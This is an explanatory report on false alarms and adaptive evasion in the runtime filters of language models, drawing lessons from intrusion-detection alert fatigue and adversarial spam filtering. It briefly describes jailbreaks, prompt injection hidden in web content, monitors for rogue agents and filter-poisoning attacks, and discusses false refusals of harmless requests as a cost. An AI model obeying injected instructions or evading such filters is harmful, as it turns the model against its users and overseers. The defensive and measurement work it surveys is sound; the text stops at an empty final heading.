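# False alarms and adaptive evasion in the runtime filters of deployed language models

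## How runtime filters work and how their errors are counted

A runtime filter, or guardrail, automatically checks a language model's inputs, outputs or actions while people are using the system. Companies that run chatbots, image generators and coding assistants add these filters because safety training alone does not reliably stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request that gets help the safeguards should have blocked. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, treats universal jailbreaks as the greatest risk of real harm.

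Most filters are classifiers, which are models that score content as allowed or not allowed and are usually smaller than the model they guard. A classifier can flag something harmless (a false positive, or false alarm) or let something harmful through (a miss). Most arguments about filters concern how many of each mistake to accept and who is affected by them.

### The path of a request

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes how the company filters requests for images. Text classifiers check the prompt before generation starts, and the system refuses a prompt that breaks policy. A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies, then examines the text and any images before they reach the generator and can stop the process. The same model inspects the finished picture before the user sees it. For biological risks, OpenAI adds a slower layer in which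 automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse in past conversations, and the company suspends some accounts.

A text chatbot follows the same order of input filter, model and output filter. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the checks on its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models review everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. A user can therefore set off a filter with text that somebody else wrote. Such text is worth checking because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, hoping to turn the model against its user. A model that browses the web is constantly exposed to this risk, and OpenAI's *Deep research*, the system card for a browsing research tool, mentions training the model to resist malicious instructions it finds online.

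Running a large reasoning classifier on every message is slow and expensive. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes two ways the company limits these problems with its in-house classifier. Smaller, faster classifiers select the content that the large one examines. (Anthropic's newer filters also have two stages.) The large classifier also sometimes runs in parallel with the conversation, so that the user does not wait but OpenAI can still intervene. However, the user may already have read part of an answer when the check finishes.

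Agents, which are models that run commands, edit files and send messages, need a further check because a filter that reads an agent's closing summary cannot undo an action such as deleting a database. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) describes a product that checks each action before it runs. Each rule pairs a short description, such as "permanently deletes data", with a decision to allow the action, block it or ask the user. A classifier scores every proposed action against every active rule, and ordinary program code turns the scores into one decision.

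### What follows a flag

The simplest response to a flag is to refuse the request. If the flag was wrong, the user loses an answer, whereas a harmful request that the filter misses usually hurts someone outside the conversation. A false alarm can also cost the user money. Anthropic bills for some requests that its classifiers stop before any output appears, including those flagged for biology. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it charges in the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest.

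Fallback is a milder response, in which a less capable model answers the flagged request. When the biology classifiers on Opus 5.5 flag a question about virology, for example, the older Opus 5 answers it and the user sees a notice. The conversation stays with the older model until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. A false alarm now leads to a weaker answer instead of no answer, so a company can tolerate more false alarms.

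With agents, the system often asks the user to approve an action before it goes ahead. Answering one needless prompt takes a few seconds, but a long run of them can cause alert fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many alarms or prompts, most of them harmless. False alarms then lead to misses, because a user who has stopped reading the prompts will approve a dangerous action along with the rest.

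Human review after the fact shifts the burden to paid reviewers and to users whom the reviewers or the system wrongly sanction. The penalties can be heavy. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI introduced warnings for attempts to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM), that these warnings come with a 24-hour suspension, and that repeated violations can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities.

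### Moving the threshold

A classifier typically gives each item a score, for instance between 0 and 1, and the filter acts on items that score above a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful items that it lets through, and the detection rate, or recall, is the share of harmful items that it flags. The table shows the results of testing an imaginary filter on 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests.

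| Threshold | Harmful requests missed (of 100) | Miss rate | Harmless requests flagged (of 10,000) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 30% | 5 | 0.05% |
| 0.7 | 15 | 15% | 30 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1% | 500 | 5% |

Every row uses the same classifier. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Reducing both requires a better classifier or better instructions for the existing one. When Beno gave a classifier named Jev 1.14 a one-sentence definition of each rule, it detected 89.3% of hazards and interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. After he added examples and counterexamples to each rule, with the threshold still at 0.5, it detected 98.2% of hazards and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions.

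Operators often choose a threshold by capping false alarms and then catching as much as they can within that cap. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tried combinations of input and output thresholds and kept those that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. Some operators deliberately accept more false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a safety margin, a band of requests that are very likely harmless but that the company blocks anyway, to be surer of catching similar requests that are harmful.

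Two filters with similar summary scores can perform very differently under the same cap on false alarms. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) set every model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe items. On harmful requests, the Iris filter and a DeepSeek model had almost the same F1 (88.8% and 88.5%), a score that combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with detection. Under the cap, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. *If you’re presenting a classifier that detects misalignment* recommends reporting detection at a fixed, very low false-positive rate. It borrows a similar argument from privacy research, where an averaged score can rate two attacks alike even though one that confidently exposes one person in a thousand is far more serious than one that does slightly better than chance on everybody.

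*TWGuard* (2026) points out that guard models built on language models commonly give a verdict in words, with a fixed cut-off. Its researchers therefore had to estimate a probability for each verdict before they could plot the trade-off.

### Precision when harm is rare

The false-positive rate and the miss rate describe a filter's behaviour on harmless and harmful items separately. Somebody who has to act on alarms wants to know how many of them are correct, and that share, the precision, also depends on the base rate: the share of all traffic that is harmful. The formula is:

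precision = (detection rate × base rate) / (detection rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The top line counts correct alarms, and the bottom line counts all alarms. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of one in 100,000. A filter with a 95% detection rate catches 95 of them. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 100,000 harmless requests, and precision comes to 95 out of roughly 100,095, near 0.1%. Cut the false-positive rate to 0.05% with detection unchanged, and about 5,000 false alarms remain. Precision rises to near 2%. (The imaginary filter in the table could not do this by moving its threshold, because at 0.05% it misses 30 harmful requests in 100.)

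Catching more harmful requests hardly improves precision. A filter that caught all 100 harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate would still have a precision of about 0.1%, because false alarms would far outnumber correct ones. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could raise only about one false alarm for every 100,000 harmless requests. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection systems long before chatbots had filters.

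Whether 2% is bad depends on what happens after a request is flagged. If people review the alarms at a minute each, 100,000 a day would take about 200 reviewers a full working day, and 5,000 would take about ten, who would spend nearly all their time on harmless requests. If the system refuses flagged requests without review, the effect on users depends on the false-positive rate. At 0.05%, the system refuses one harmless request in 2,000, which many companies would accept.

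The same formula can make a filter look good when the base rate is high. *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for agents that go rogue, applies it to a language model acting as judge, with 95.4% detection and 5.6% false positives. The paper uses a base rate of 8.1%, the share of rogue cases in its test set, which gives a precision of about 60%. It calls that base rate realistic, but 8.1% seems high for ordinary traffic. At one harmful item in 100,000, the same judge would have a precision of about 0.02%. Many test sets contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, so precision measured on them is a poor guide to the precision a moderator will see. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text filter, therefore recalculates precision for assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, using the pessimistic end of its margins of error. Precision is also misleading on its own, because a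 filter can reach a high value by flagging very little, as *TRACE* (2026) warns.

### Why published rates are hard to compare

A filter's false-positive rate depends on what is counted, and publishers count different things. In Beno's test of Jev 1.14 with short definitions, the rate was 2.49% when he counted each rule's judgement separately. But each action was checked against 23 rules, and one false alarm was enough to interrupt it, so 30.6% of harmless actions were interrupted. If the rules' errors had been independent, the share would have been about 44%. It was lower because the errors tended to fall on the same actions.

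Chat filters raise the same difficulty, because their errors can be counted per conversation or per query. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the filters increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives the figure for the successor system as 0.05% of queries. If a conversation holds ten queries and refusals occur at random, 0.05% of queries is about 0.5% of conversations, and a company could publish either number for the same filter.

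Strictly, the 0.05% is a refusal rate, not a false-positive rate. Anthropic's announcement calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the percentage of all production queries (requests from real users) that the system refused. It comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a filter runs on live traffic without acting on it. Nobody had labelled that traffic as harmful or harmless, so the refusal rate is used to approximate the false-positive rate. The approximation is good when harmful requests are rare. In the example of 10 million requests, a 0.05% refusal rate means 5,000 refusals, of which at most 100 can be correct. The approximation is poor during an attack or on a service that attracts many harmful requests, and the refusal rate doesn't measure misses at any base rate. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filter for agents, notes more generally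 that allow and block rates are not estimates of error rates without examples whose correct labels are known.

Labelling a random sample is impractical when harmful requests are rare. At a base rate of one in 100,000, a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 requests to find a single harmful one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) belongs to a line of work that avoids this by using a model's scores to guide sampling, correcting statistically for the uneven selection, and using a language model to label the sample.

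Companies have labels for their test sets, but they often fill those sets with hard cases on purpose. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports a precision of 0.733 and a recall of 0.688 for one filter on 29 cases, many of them written to slip past it, and cautions that the figures show how the filter fails but not how often it would fail on real traffic. OpenAI attaches a similar warning to its image generator's results, which also show how much an error rate depends on which images are counted. In the standard mode, the prompt and image checks together caught 96.1% of the policy-breaking images that the generator produced from adversarial prompts. In the slower "thinking" mode they caught only 87.5%, so their miss rate was about three times as high. But the thinking mode produced far fewer policy-breaking images to begin with, so about 99%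 of all the images in each mode were either harmless or caught.

On November 16, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier for CSAM images. The card has a section on how to understand precision in online evaluation, meaning evaluation on live uploads. ROOST, which makes free safety tools and worked with OpenAI on the launch, says in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that the card explains why precision can look very different on real traffic than on a held-out test set. One reason, which follows from the formula, is that a test set and a stream of uploads can have very different base rates.

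OpenAI estimates that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones, Newsroom America reports. Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be correct. This comparison doesn't require knowing the base rate or how many abusive images both tools missed. Results from outside partners are harder to compare. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, while at invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The two figures cover different flags and outcomes, and the services' base rates may also differ.

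An overall miss rate can also hide large differences between groups. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) highlights the card's breakdown by race, in which the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups reported.

All of these measurements also use a fixed set of harmful items. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence or its answers, and Anthropic has observed jailbreaks evolving in this way as its models became harder to fool. A 5% miss rate on last month's attacks therefore can't be used to predict the miss rate on next month's. An attacker who can keep trying also needs only one attempt to succeed.

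## Intrusion detection: false alarms and the analysts who read them

An intrusion detection system searches network traffic and computer logs for signs of an attack and raises an alert, or alarm, when it finds them. In a large organisation, the alerts go to a security operations centre, where analysts decide which ones to investigate. Research on these systems began around 1980, so security teams were dealing with rare attacks and frequent false alarms decades before companies put filters around chatbots.

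### Signatures and anomalies

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) divides detectors into two types. A signature-based system compares activity with descriptions of known attacks. An anomaly-based system learns how a user or machine normally behaves and flags whatever is unusual.

Signature-based systems tend to miss attacks that nobody has described yet. In a large test for DARPA, the US defence research agency, such systems' detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to them. Their false alarms depend on how broad the signatures are, because a broad signature catches more variants of an attack but also more harmless activity that resembles it. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports an example from an analyst whose customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database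 command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack.

An anomaly-based system can detect a new kind of attack, or an employee who misuses legitimate access. But people often do unusual things for innocent reasons, and these can also cause alarms. An attacker may also be able to gradually train the system to treat malicious activity as normal. Axelsson compared the test results published at the time and found that the anomaly-based systems had false-positive rates at least ten times higher than he thought a system could have and still be usable, while the best signature-based systems came close to his target.

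### Axelsson's base-rate argument

The target came from a calculation that Axelsson first published in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). He imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Its computers wrote 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A single security officer, who probably had other duties, dealt with the alarms.

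The table applies the precision formula to these assumptions.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision if the system detects every intrusion | Precision if it detects 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |

As in the earlier example of 10 million requests, false alarms lower precision far more than misses do. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detection system's ability to suppress false alarms limits what it can do more than its ability to recognise attacks does. At his imaginary site, he concluded, the false-positive rate had to be below 1 in 100,000. He thought that even an officer who had time to check 100 alarms a day would learn to ignore them all after finding that 98% were false.

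The arithmetic is sound, but it covers only how far an officer can believe an alarm, not the damage from missed intrusions. A system that detects 70% of intrusions would miss about four a week at this site. Axelsson's claim about the officer's behaviour was also an assumption. He acknowledged that nobody had tested it experimentally in intrusion detection, and he relied on research from power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators lose trust in a device well before half of its alarms are false.

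### An experiment on false alarms and judgement

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested part of this assumption. Fifty-one volunteers at an American university played the role of a junior analyst. Each judged 50 alarms about "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in the time between logins. Half of the alarms were false in one group, and 86% were false in the other. Nobody told the participants these proportions or whether their answers were right.

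The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks that they escalated to a senior analyst (medians of 83% and 86%). The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, and only 33% of the alarms it escalated were real, compared with 80% in the other group.

Most of that last difference arises because a larger share of the second group's alarms were false. Suppose an analyst always escalates 80% of real attacks and 20% of false alarms. If the analyst sees 25 of each, as in the first group, 80% of the escalated alarms will be real. With 7 real attacks and 43 false alarms, as in the second, that share falls to 39%, although the analyst's judgement hasn't changed. Both groups judged about three-quarters of the alarms correctly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that false alarms waste time than that they make people worse at spotting attacks.

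The experiment also lasted less than an hour, which is too short to show how months of false alarms affect someone. The paper mentions an earlier phishing experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, where people did become worse at detecting attacks, but only when 99% of the emails were harmless.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

For many working analysts, the share of alerts that are false is closer to 99% than to 50%. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners, then interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres for about an hour each. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the paper's title is one interviewee's estimate.

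When the researchers asked what counted as a false positive, analysts distinguished false alarms, in which the tool was wrong, from what one of them called benign triggers. In a benign trigger, the rule works as its author intended, but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java will flag every old machine that a company has decided to keep. The researchers found that most of the 99% were benign triggers. This may explain why an earlier interview study, by Kokulu and colleagues, found that analysts didn't consider false positives a major problem.

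A more accurate detector would still raise alerts for benign triggers. To dismiss such an alert, an analyst needs to know something about the organisation, such as its working hours or which company it has just bought.

The interviews also describe pressures that increase the number of alarms people have to read. Analysts who monitor other companies' networks often fear failing to report something, so they pass on many alarms to be safe, and their customers then have to read them. But when a tool doesn't explain why it raised an alert, analysts may be unable to tell whether anything happened and may do nothing.

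The best-known ignored alert is from 2013, when a security tool at the American retailer Target detected malware that thieves were using to steal customers' card details. Alahmadi and colleagues report that analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off. Many security teams do the same because they don't trust a tool with frequent false alarms to act without a human.

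These are accounts from a small number of people whom the researchers mostly reached through professional contacts. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, instead counted alerts. They obtained 115 million network alerts from the security operations centre of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, covering 2018 to 2022. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 a day and had a team of nine. Even at 24,000, each member would have to deal with one alert every 11 seconds through an eight-hour day. (From 2020, software handled some of the alerts by blocking the source automatically.)

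The researchers then sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the last 20 months by cause:

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Benign triggers | 49% |
| Attacks that failed | 27% |
| Unknown | 24% |
| Successful attacks | 0.01% |

The benign triggers included 2.7 million alerts caused by outside firms the centre had hired to test its security, and 2.5 million that were mostly notices of logging failures. The 49% is a minimum, since the researchers counted only clear cases. The centre is unusual because scientists all over the world connect to its machines, so the proportions may differ at a bank or hospital.

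Yang and colleagues also looked at 11 successful attacks from those four years. In four of them, the network alerts did not reveal the attack, and the centre learned of it from users or other sources. In another, somebody was mining cryptocurrency on the centre's computers. The team caught that attack, although the only relevant alert was one of 24,921 that day. Fewer false alarms would have made that alert easier to find, but would not have helped with the four attacks that the alerts missed. Yang and colleagues consider missed attacks as worrying as false alarms, and their evidence is a good reason to qualify Axelsson's conclusion.

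In a more recent field study, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European centre six cases drawn from its own alarms. The analysts decided correctly in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain a case correctly. An analyst who doesn't know why an alarm was false will struggle to fix the rule behind it and so reduce future alarms. Because the participants had to answer every case, the study didn't measure how often analysts ignore alerts on a busy day.

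### Alarms at the hospital bedside

Hospital researchers have measured responses to alarms more directly. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, summarises a study in which Bonafide and colleagues observed nurses at a children's hospital (*Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, 2017). According to Becker's Hospital Review, in *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, the researchers analysed 551 hours of video of 38 nurses caring for 100 children. The monitors sounded 11,745 alarms, about 21 an hour, and 50 of them (0.4%) required action. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes.

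However, HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) adds that nurses responded to the 50 critical alarms in about a minute on average. Nearly all the other alarms were valid in that the monitor had measured correctly, which makes them much like benign triggers. The nurses could evidently tell many of the urgent alarms from the rest, perhaps because they knew their patients. But they responded more slowly towards the end of the working day, so some of the delay was probably due to fatigue rather than good judgement.

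### Four remedies and the evidence for them

**Tuning.** The most direct remedy is to rewrite the rules that cause needless alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) takes up the criticism that machine-learning tools for sorting alerts are "end of pipe" solutions, because they deal with excess alerts only after the rules have produced them. The analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed reviewed their rules regularly and had the most confidence in rules they had written for a particular network. Tuning can also reduce misses. The Illinois centre missed an earlier case of cryptocurrency mining, then wrote a new rule that caught the later one.

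In the Illinois data, tuning that exempted every known benign trigger would have removed about half of the alerts. But identifying those triggers took the researchers and two of the centre's analysts a great deal of manual work, and some of the harmless scanners on the network were not in anyone's records. An exemption also creates a blind spot if an attacker takes over the exempted machine.

Hospitals face a similar trade-off when they adjust their monitors. In a Kenyan neonatal unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. Waiting 30 seconds before raising an alarm would have eliminated most of them, but staff would have learned of every longer episode half a minute later. In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13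 publications on reducing noise and alarms in intensive care. They found that the benefits varied, that packages of several measures had not been shown to work better than single ones, and that it was unclear whether improvements lasted.

**Grouping.** Many centres combine related alerts, so that an analyst reads one report about a machine instead of 50 alerts. Several interviewees trusted these combined alarms more than alerts from a single tool, because multiple independent signs of an attack are more convincing than one. But grouping can discard information that an investigator needs later. At the Illinois centre, the monitoring tool summarised an attacker's scan of many computers as one alert, without listing them. Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 52% of the 14.4 million alerts. They recovered many of the other targets from connection logs, which the centre deletes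 after two years.

Analysts who can't read every alert can start with those most likely to be real. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested a method that raises an alert's priority when, for example, several different rules have flagged the same machine within an hour. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen real alert would rank above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for a random order. The method averaged 0.92 across eight sets of alerts, compared with 0.72 for ranking by the severity level that each rule's author had assigned.

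The method will probably perform less well in practice, for two reasons. First, its best results used alerts from both before and after the one it was ranking. When it used only earlier alerts, as it must to rank an alert immediately, the average fell to 0.75, barely better than severity levels. Second, between 1% and 98% of the alerts in the eight sets were real, compared with 0.01% in Illinois. When real alerts are that rare, even a good ranking can leave many false ones at the top of the list. Companies that have adopted the method report large improvements (one said its share of false positives had fallen from 78% to 48%), but Uetz and colleagues describe this evidence as anecdotal, and they did not test whether analysts became less tired or caught more attacks.

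**Automatic triage.** Some systems close alerts without a human. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) presents one developed largely at the security company Sophos. In a review of such systems, *CORTEX* (2025) explains that AACT imitates analysts' past actions, closing alerts that look harmless and escalating critical ones. It adds that the leading systems have reportedly reduced analysts' work and missed few attacks. However, a system trained this way can also learn analysts' mistakes.

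Newer systems use language models to investigate alerts. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent recognised 97.1% of 475 real incidents and rejected 73.4% of 319 false alarms. The paper reports that human analysts typically recognise 85–90% of real incidents and reject 70–80% of false alarms, but those ranges come from general operational data, not from people working on the same cases. The agent's results are impressive for a test set in which most cases were real, but if it performed equally well on 24,000 alerts a day, almost all false, it would still pass about 6,400 to the analysts.

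*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports analysts' workload together with the share of attacks missed, because a system could reduce workload to zero by closing every alert. Human review can also reduce false alarms while causing more attacks to be missed. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a system whose alarms go to analysts who recognise 90% of real attacks. When the analysts review every alarm instead of about one in eight, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the detection rate also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%. These figures don't come from a working centre, but any reviewer who sometimes dismisses a real attack will lower the detection rate.

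### What carries over to language models

The same base-rate arithmetic applies to language model filters, which also have a close equivalent of benign triggers. A virologist's question about a dangerous pathogen may match a filter's rule exactly and still be legitimate because of who is asking. A classifier that understands the text better won't necessarily help. Security analysts can check a list of machines or phone the customer, but a filter often has little information beyond the conversation.

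A false intrusion alert wastes the time of the analyst who investigates it, whereas a false refusal denies a user the answer, usually without any investigation. But false refusals are spread over many users rather than concentrated on one analyst. Axelsson wanted most alarms to be correct so that a security officer would keep taking them seriously. An automatic refusal doesn't depend on anyone's attention, so a filter can be useful at a precision that would be unworkable in his example. His concern still applies where people have to respond, such as when moderators review flagged accounts or developers approve an agent's actions.

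A team that removes the analyst also loses the analyst's verdicts on which alerts were false, which it could use to improve the rules. An automatic refusal gets no such verdict unless the user appeals or somebody reviews the request later.

When a chatbot refuses a request, an attacker knows at once that the attempt failed and can try another wording, whereas an intrusion detection system can alert the defenders without the intruder noticing. Axelsson's calculation assumed a fixed two intrusions a day and a fixed detection rate. He recognised that this was optimistic for commercial systems, because intruders could learn the signatures and change their techniques to avoid them.

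## Spam filters and exploit checks: opponents who adapt

Most spam filters learn to separate wanted from unwanted email using examples that people have labelled. Simple learning filters worked well at first, as Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues recount in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). Spammers then began adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. When engineers taught the filters to detect these tricks, spammers switched to new ones.

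### A game between filter and sender

Dalvi and colleagues studied a naive Bayes classifier, which was then the standard kind of spam filter. It checks a message for many features, such as whether a particular word appears, and adds up how strongly each one suggests spam:

score = log(P(spam) / P(wanted)) + Σ log(P(feature | spam) / P(feature | wanted))

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each term in the sum is positive if the feature is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in wanted mail. The filter blocks messages that score above a threshold.

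The paper treats filtering as a two-player game. The filter's owner gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes. The sender gains when spam gets through, but every change to a message reduces that gain, because a heavily edited advertisement sells less. The sender therefore looks for the least damaging changes that bring the score below the threshold, and makes them only if the loss is smaller than the value of a delivered message.

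A filter can anticipate this. For any message x′ that arrives, it works out which spam messages the sender would have disguised as x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the sender would send as x′

If the total is high enough, the filter blocks the message despite its innocent words.

The researchers tested the idea on 2,412 wanted messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulated sender could add up to 20 words to a message, or replace up to 20 with synonyms. These are the results when blocking a wanted message cost ten times as much as missing spam:

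| Sender | Filter | Spam missed (of 481) | Wanted messages blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | Standard | 94 | 2 |
| Adds words | Standard | 481 | 2 |
| Adds words | Anticipates the sender | 93 | 0 |
| Uses synonyms | Standard | 408 | 2 |
| Uses synonyms | Anticipates the sender | 164 | 1 |

Anticipating spammers' disguises also reduced false alarms. If spammers disguise nearly everything, a message that openly looks like spam is probably innocent, so the filter can let it through. This inference would be risky with real email, since many spammers don't disguise their messages.

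The results are a best case for the filter in other ways too. Each side knew the other's costs, and the sender knew exactly how the standard filter worked but did not suspect that it had changed. The researchers also ran many rounds in which the sender added words and each side responded to the other. The anticipating filter beat the standard one in every round, but the two sides never reached a stable state. When the sender overused an innocent word, the filter came to associate it with spam. The sender then dropped the word, and the filter began to treat it as innocent again.

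### What a sender can learn by testing a filter

Real spammers don't start with complete knowledge of a filter, but they can open an email account and see which of their test messages arrive. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, measured how much such tests reveal. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up weights but chooses them differently. They set both to block 10% of wanted mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to inconsistent labelling.

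The sender does not need to reconstruct the whole filter. Lowd and Meek proved that even working out whether a given word can ever affect the verdict may be impractically hard. But they also proved that a sender can find a successful disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a manageable number of test messages. In their experiments, over half of the disguises were within 17% of the minimum, and the worst needed 50% more changes than necessary. The median search took about 261,000 test messages against the naive Bayes filter and 119,000 against the other. When the sender considered only 1,000 common words, these fell to about 25,000 and 10,000. (The figures leave out the 16% and 28% of runs in which the search could not get started.)

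A spammer can also reuse what one search reveals. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, counted how many words a sender would have to add to get half of the currently blocked spam through:

| Sender's approach | Naive Bayes: words added (test messages used) | Maximum entropy: words added (test messages used) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public text | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
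| Short search | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Long search | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter on ordinary mail, at the same false-positive rate. But it was much easier to evade after a search, because it gave some words very large weights. A filter's accuracy on ordinary traffic is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist an opponent.

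Lowd and Meek also briefly tried a lower false-positive rate of 5% and found the filters easier to evade. This makes sense, because with a higher threshold, a typical blocked message needs a smaller drop in its spam score to get through. Reducing false alarms can therefore increase misses in two ways, by letting through more existing spam and by making new spam easier to disguise.

They doubted that making the filter's answers inconsistent would solve the problem, because a sender could repeat each test and average the results, while the deliberate mistakes would hurt users. Whether a search is worth the effort depends on how much mail the sender hopes to deliver. They estimated that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable to get 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

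### Why filters remain useful

Retraining was the only effective defence that Lowd and Meek found. Their attacks reduced the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and almost 100%. After they retrained the filters on recent mail that included disguised spam, the amount blocked returned to within about 1.5% of its original level. However, the simulated sender kept using the same words. In practice, retraining works only if it is faster than the sender's search for new words, and Lowd and Meek said they could only assume and hope that it is.

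Retraining a filter requires fresh labels, which users supply when they mark messages as spam. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, says that a new language model at Gmail reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than before. Wen, who managed the product, also says that a second wave of attacks typically comes during the holiday season, as attackers adjust to the filters and Google adjusts in turn.

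An attacker who can influence a spam filter's training mail can also damage the filter by making it raise false alarms. Nelson and colleagues showed in 2008 that controlling 1% of the training messages could make a filter unusable. A targeted version of the attack could keep a chosen email out of the victim's inbox 90% of the time. One of the two defences they tried significantly reduced the damage from the untargeted attack.

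**Sender reputation.** Providers also track who sends unwanted mail. Google sets a 0.3% limit on the share of a sender's messages that recipients report as spam. *Mailgun Adds Alerts at Google's 0.3% Spam Rate Limit* (Touil, 2026) describes a mailing service that now warns its customers when they reach that limit. Senders with a good record can also get lighter filtering. *Gmail is making it harder to ignore political fundraising emails* (Horne, 2026) reports that Google lets verified American political committees avoid Gmail's usual spam filtering if they stay below the same limit.

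Spammers can easily reword a message, but a good reputation takes time to build, so some attackers use someone else's. Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, describe fraudulent messages that arrived through Atlassian's Jira, a legitimate business service, and through a business email account that criminals had probably taken over. Both passed the checks on the sender's identity. Three months later, Răileanu and Luca found that many attacks left the harmful part out of the email and showed it only after the recipient followed a link.

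A filter can make spam unprofitable even if it lets thousands of messages through. Suppose a spammer spends $500 to send 10 million messages, and one recipient in 100,000 buys something that earns the spammer $50. With no filter, the spammer makes 100 sales and takes in $5,000. If a filter blocks 99% of the messages, the spammer makes one sale and loses $450. If a better disguise got 5% of the messages through, the spammer would take in $250 and still lose money.

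An email provider can also remove some of the malicious messages its filter missed. Microsoft reports that its Defender product removed an average of 45% of the malicious messages that had reached inboxes, although a recipient may open a message before Defender removes it.

### Current error rates

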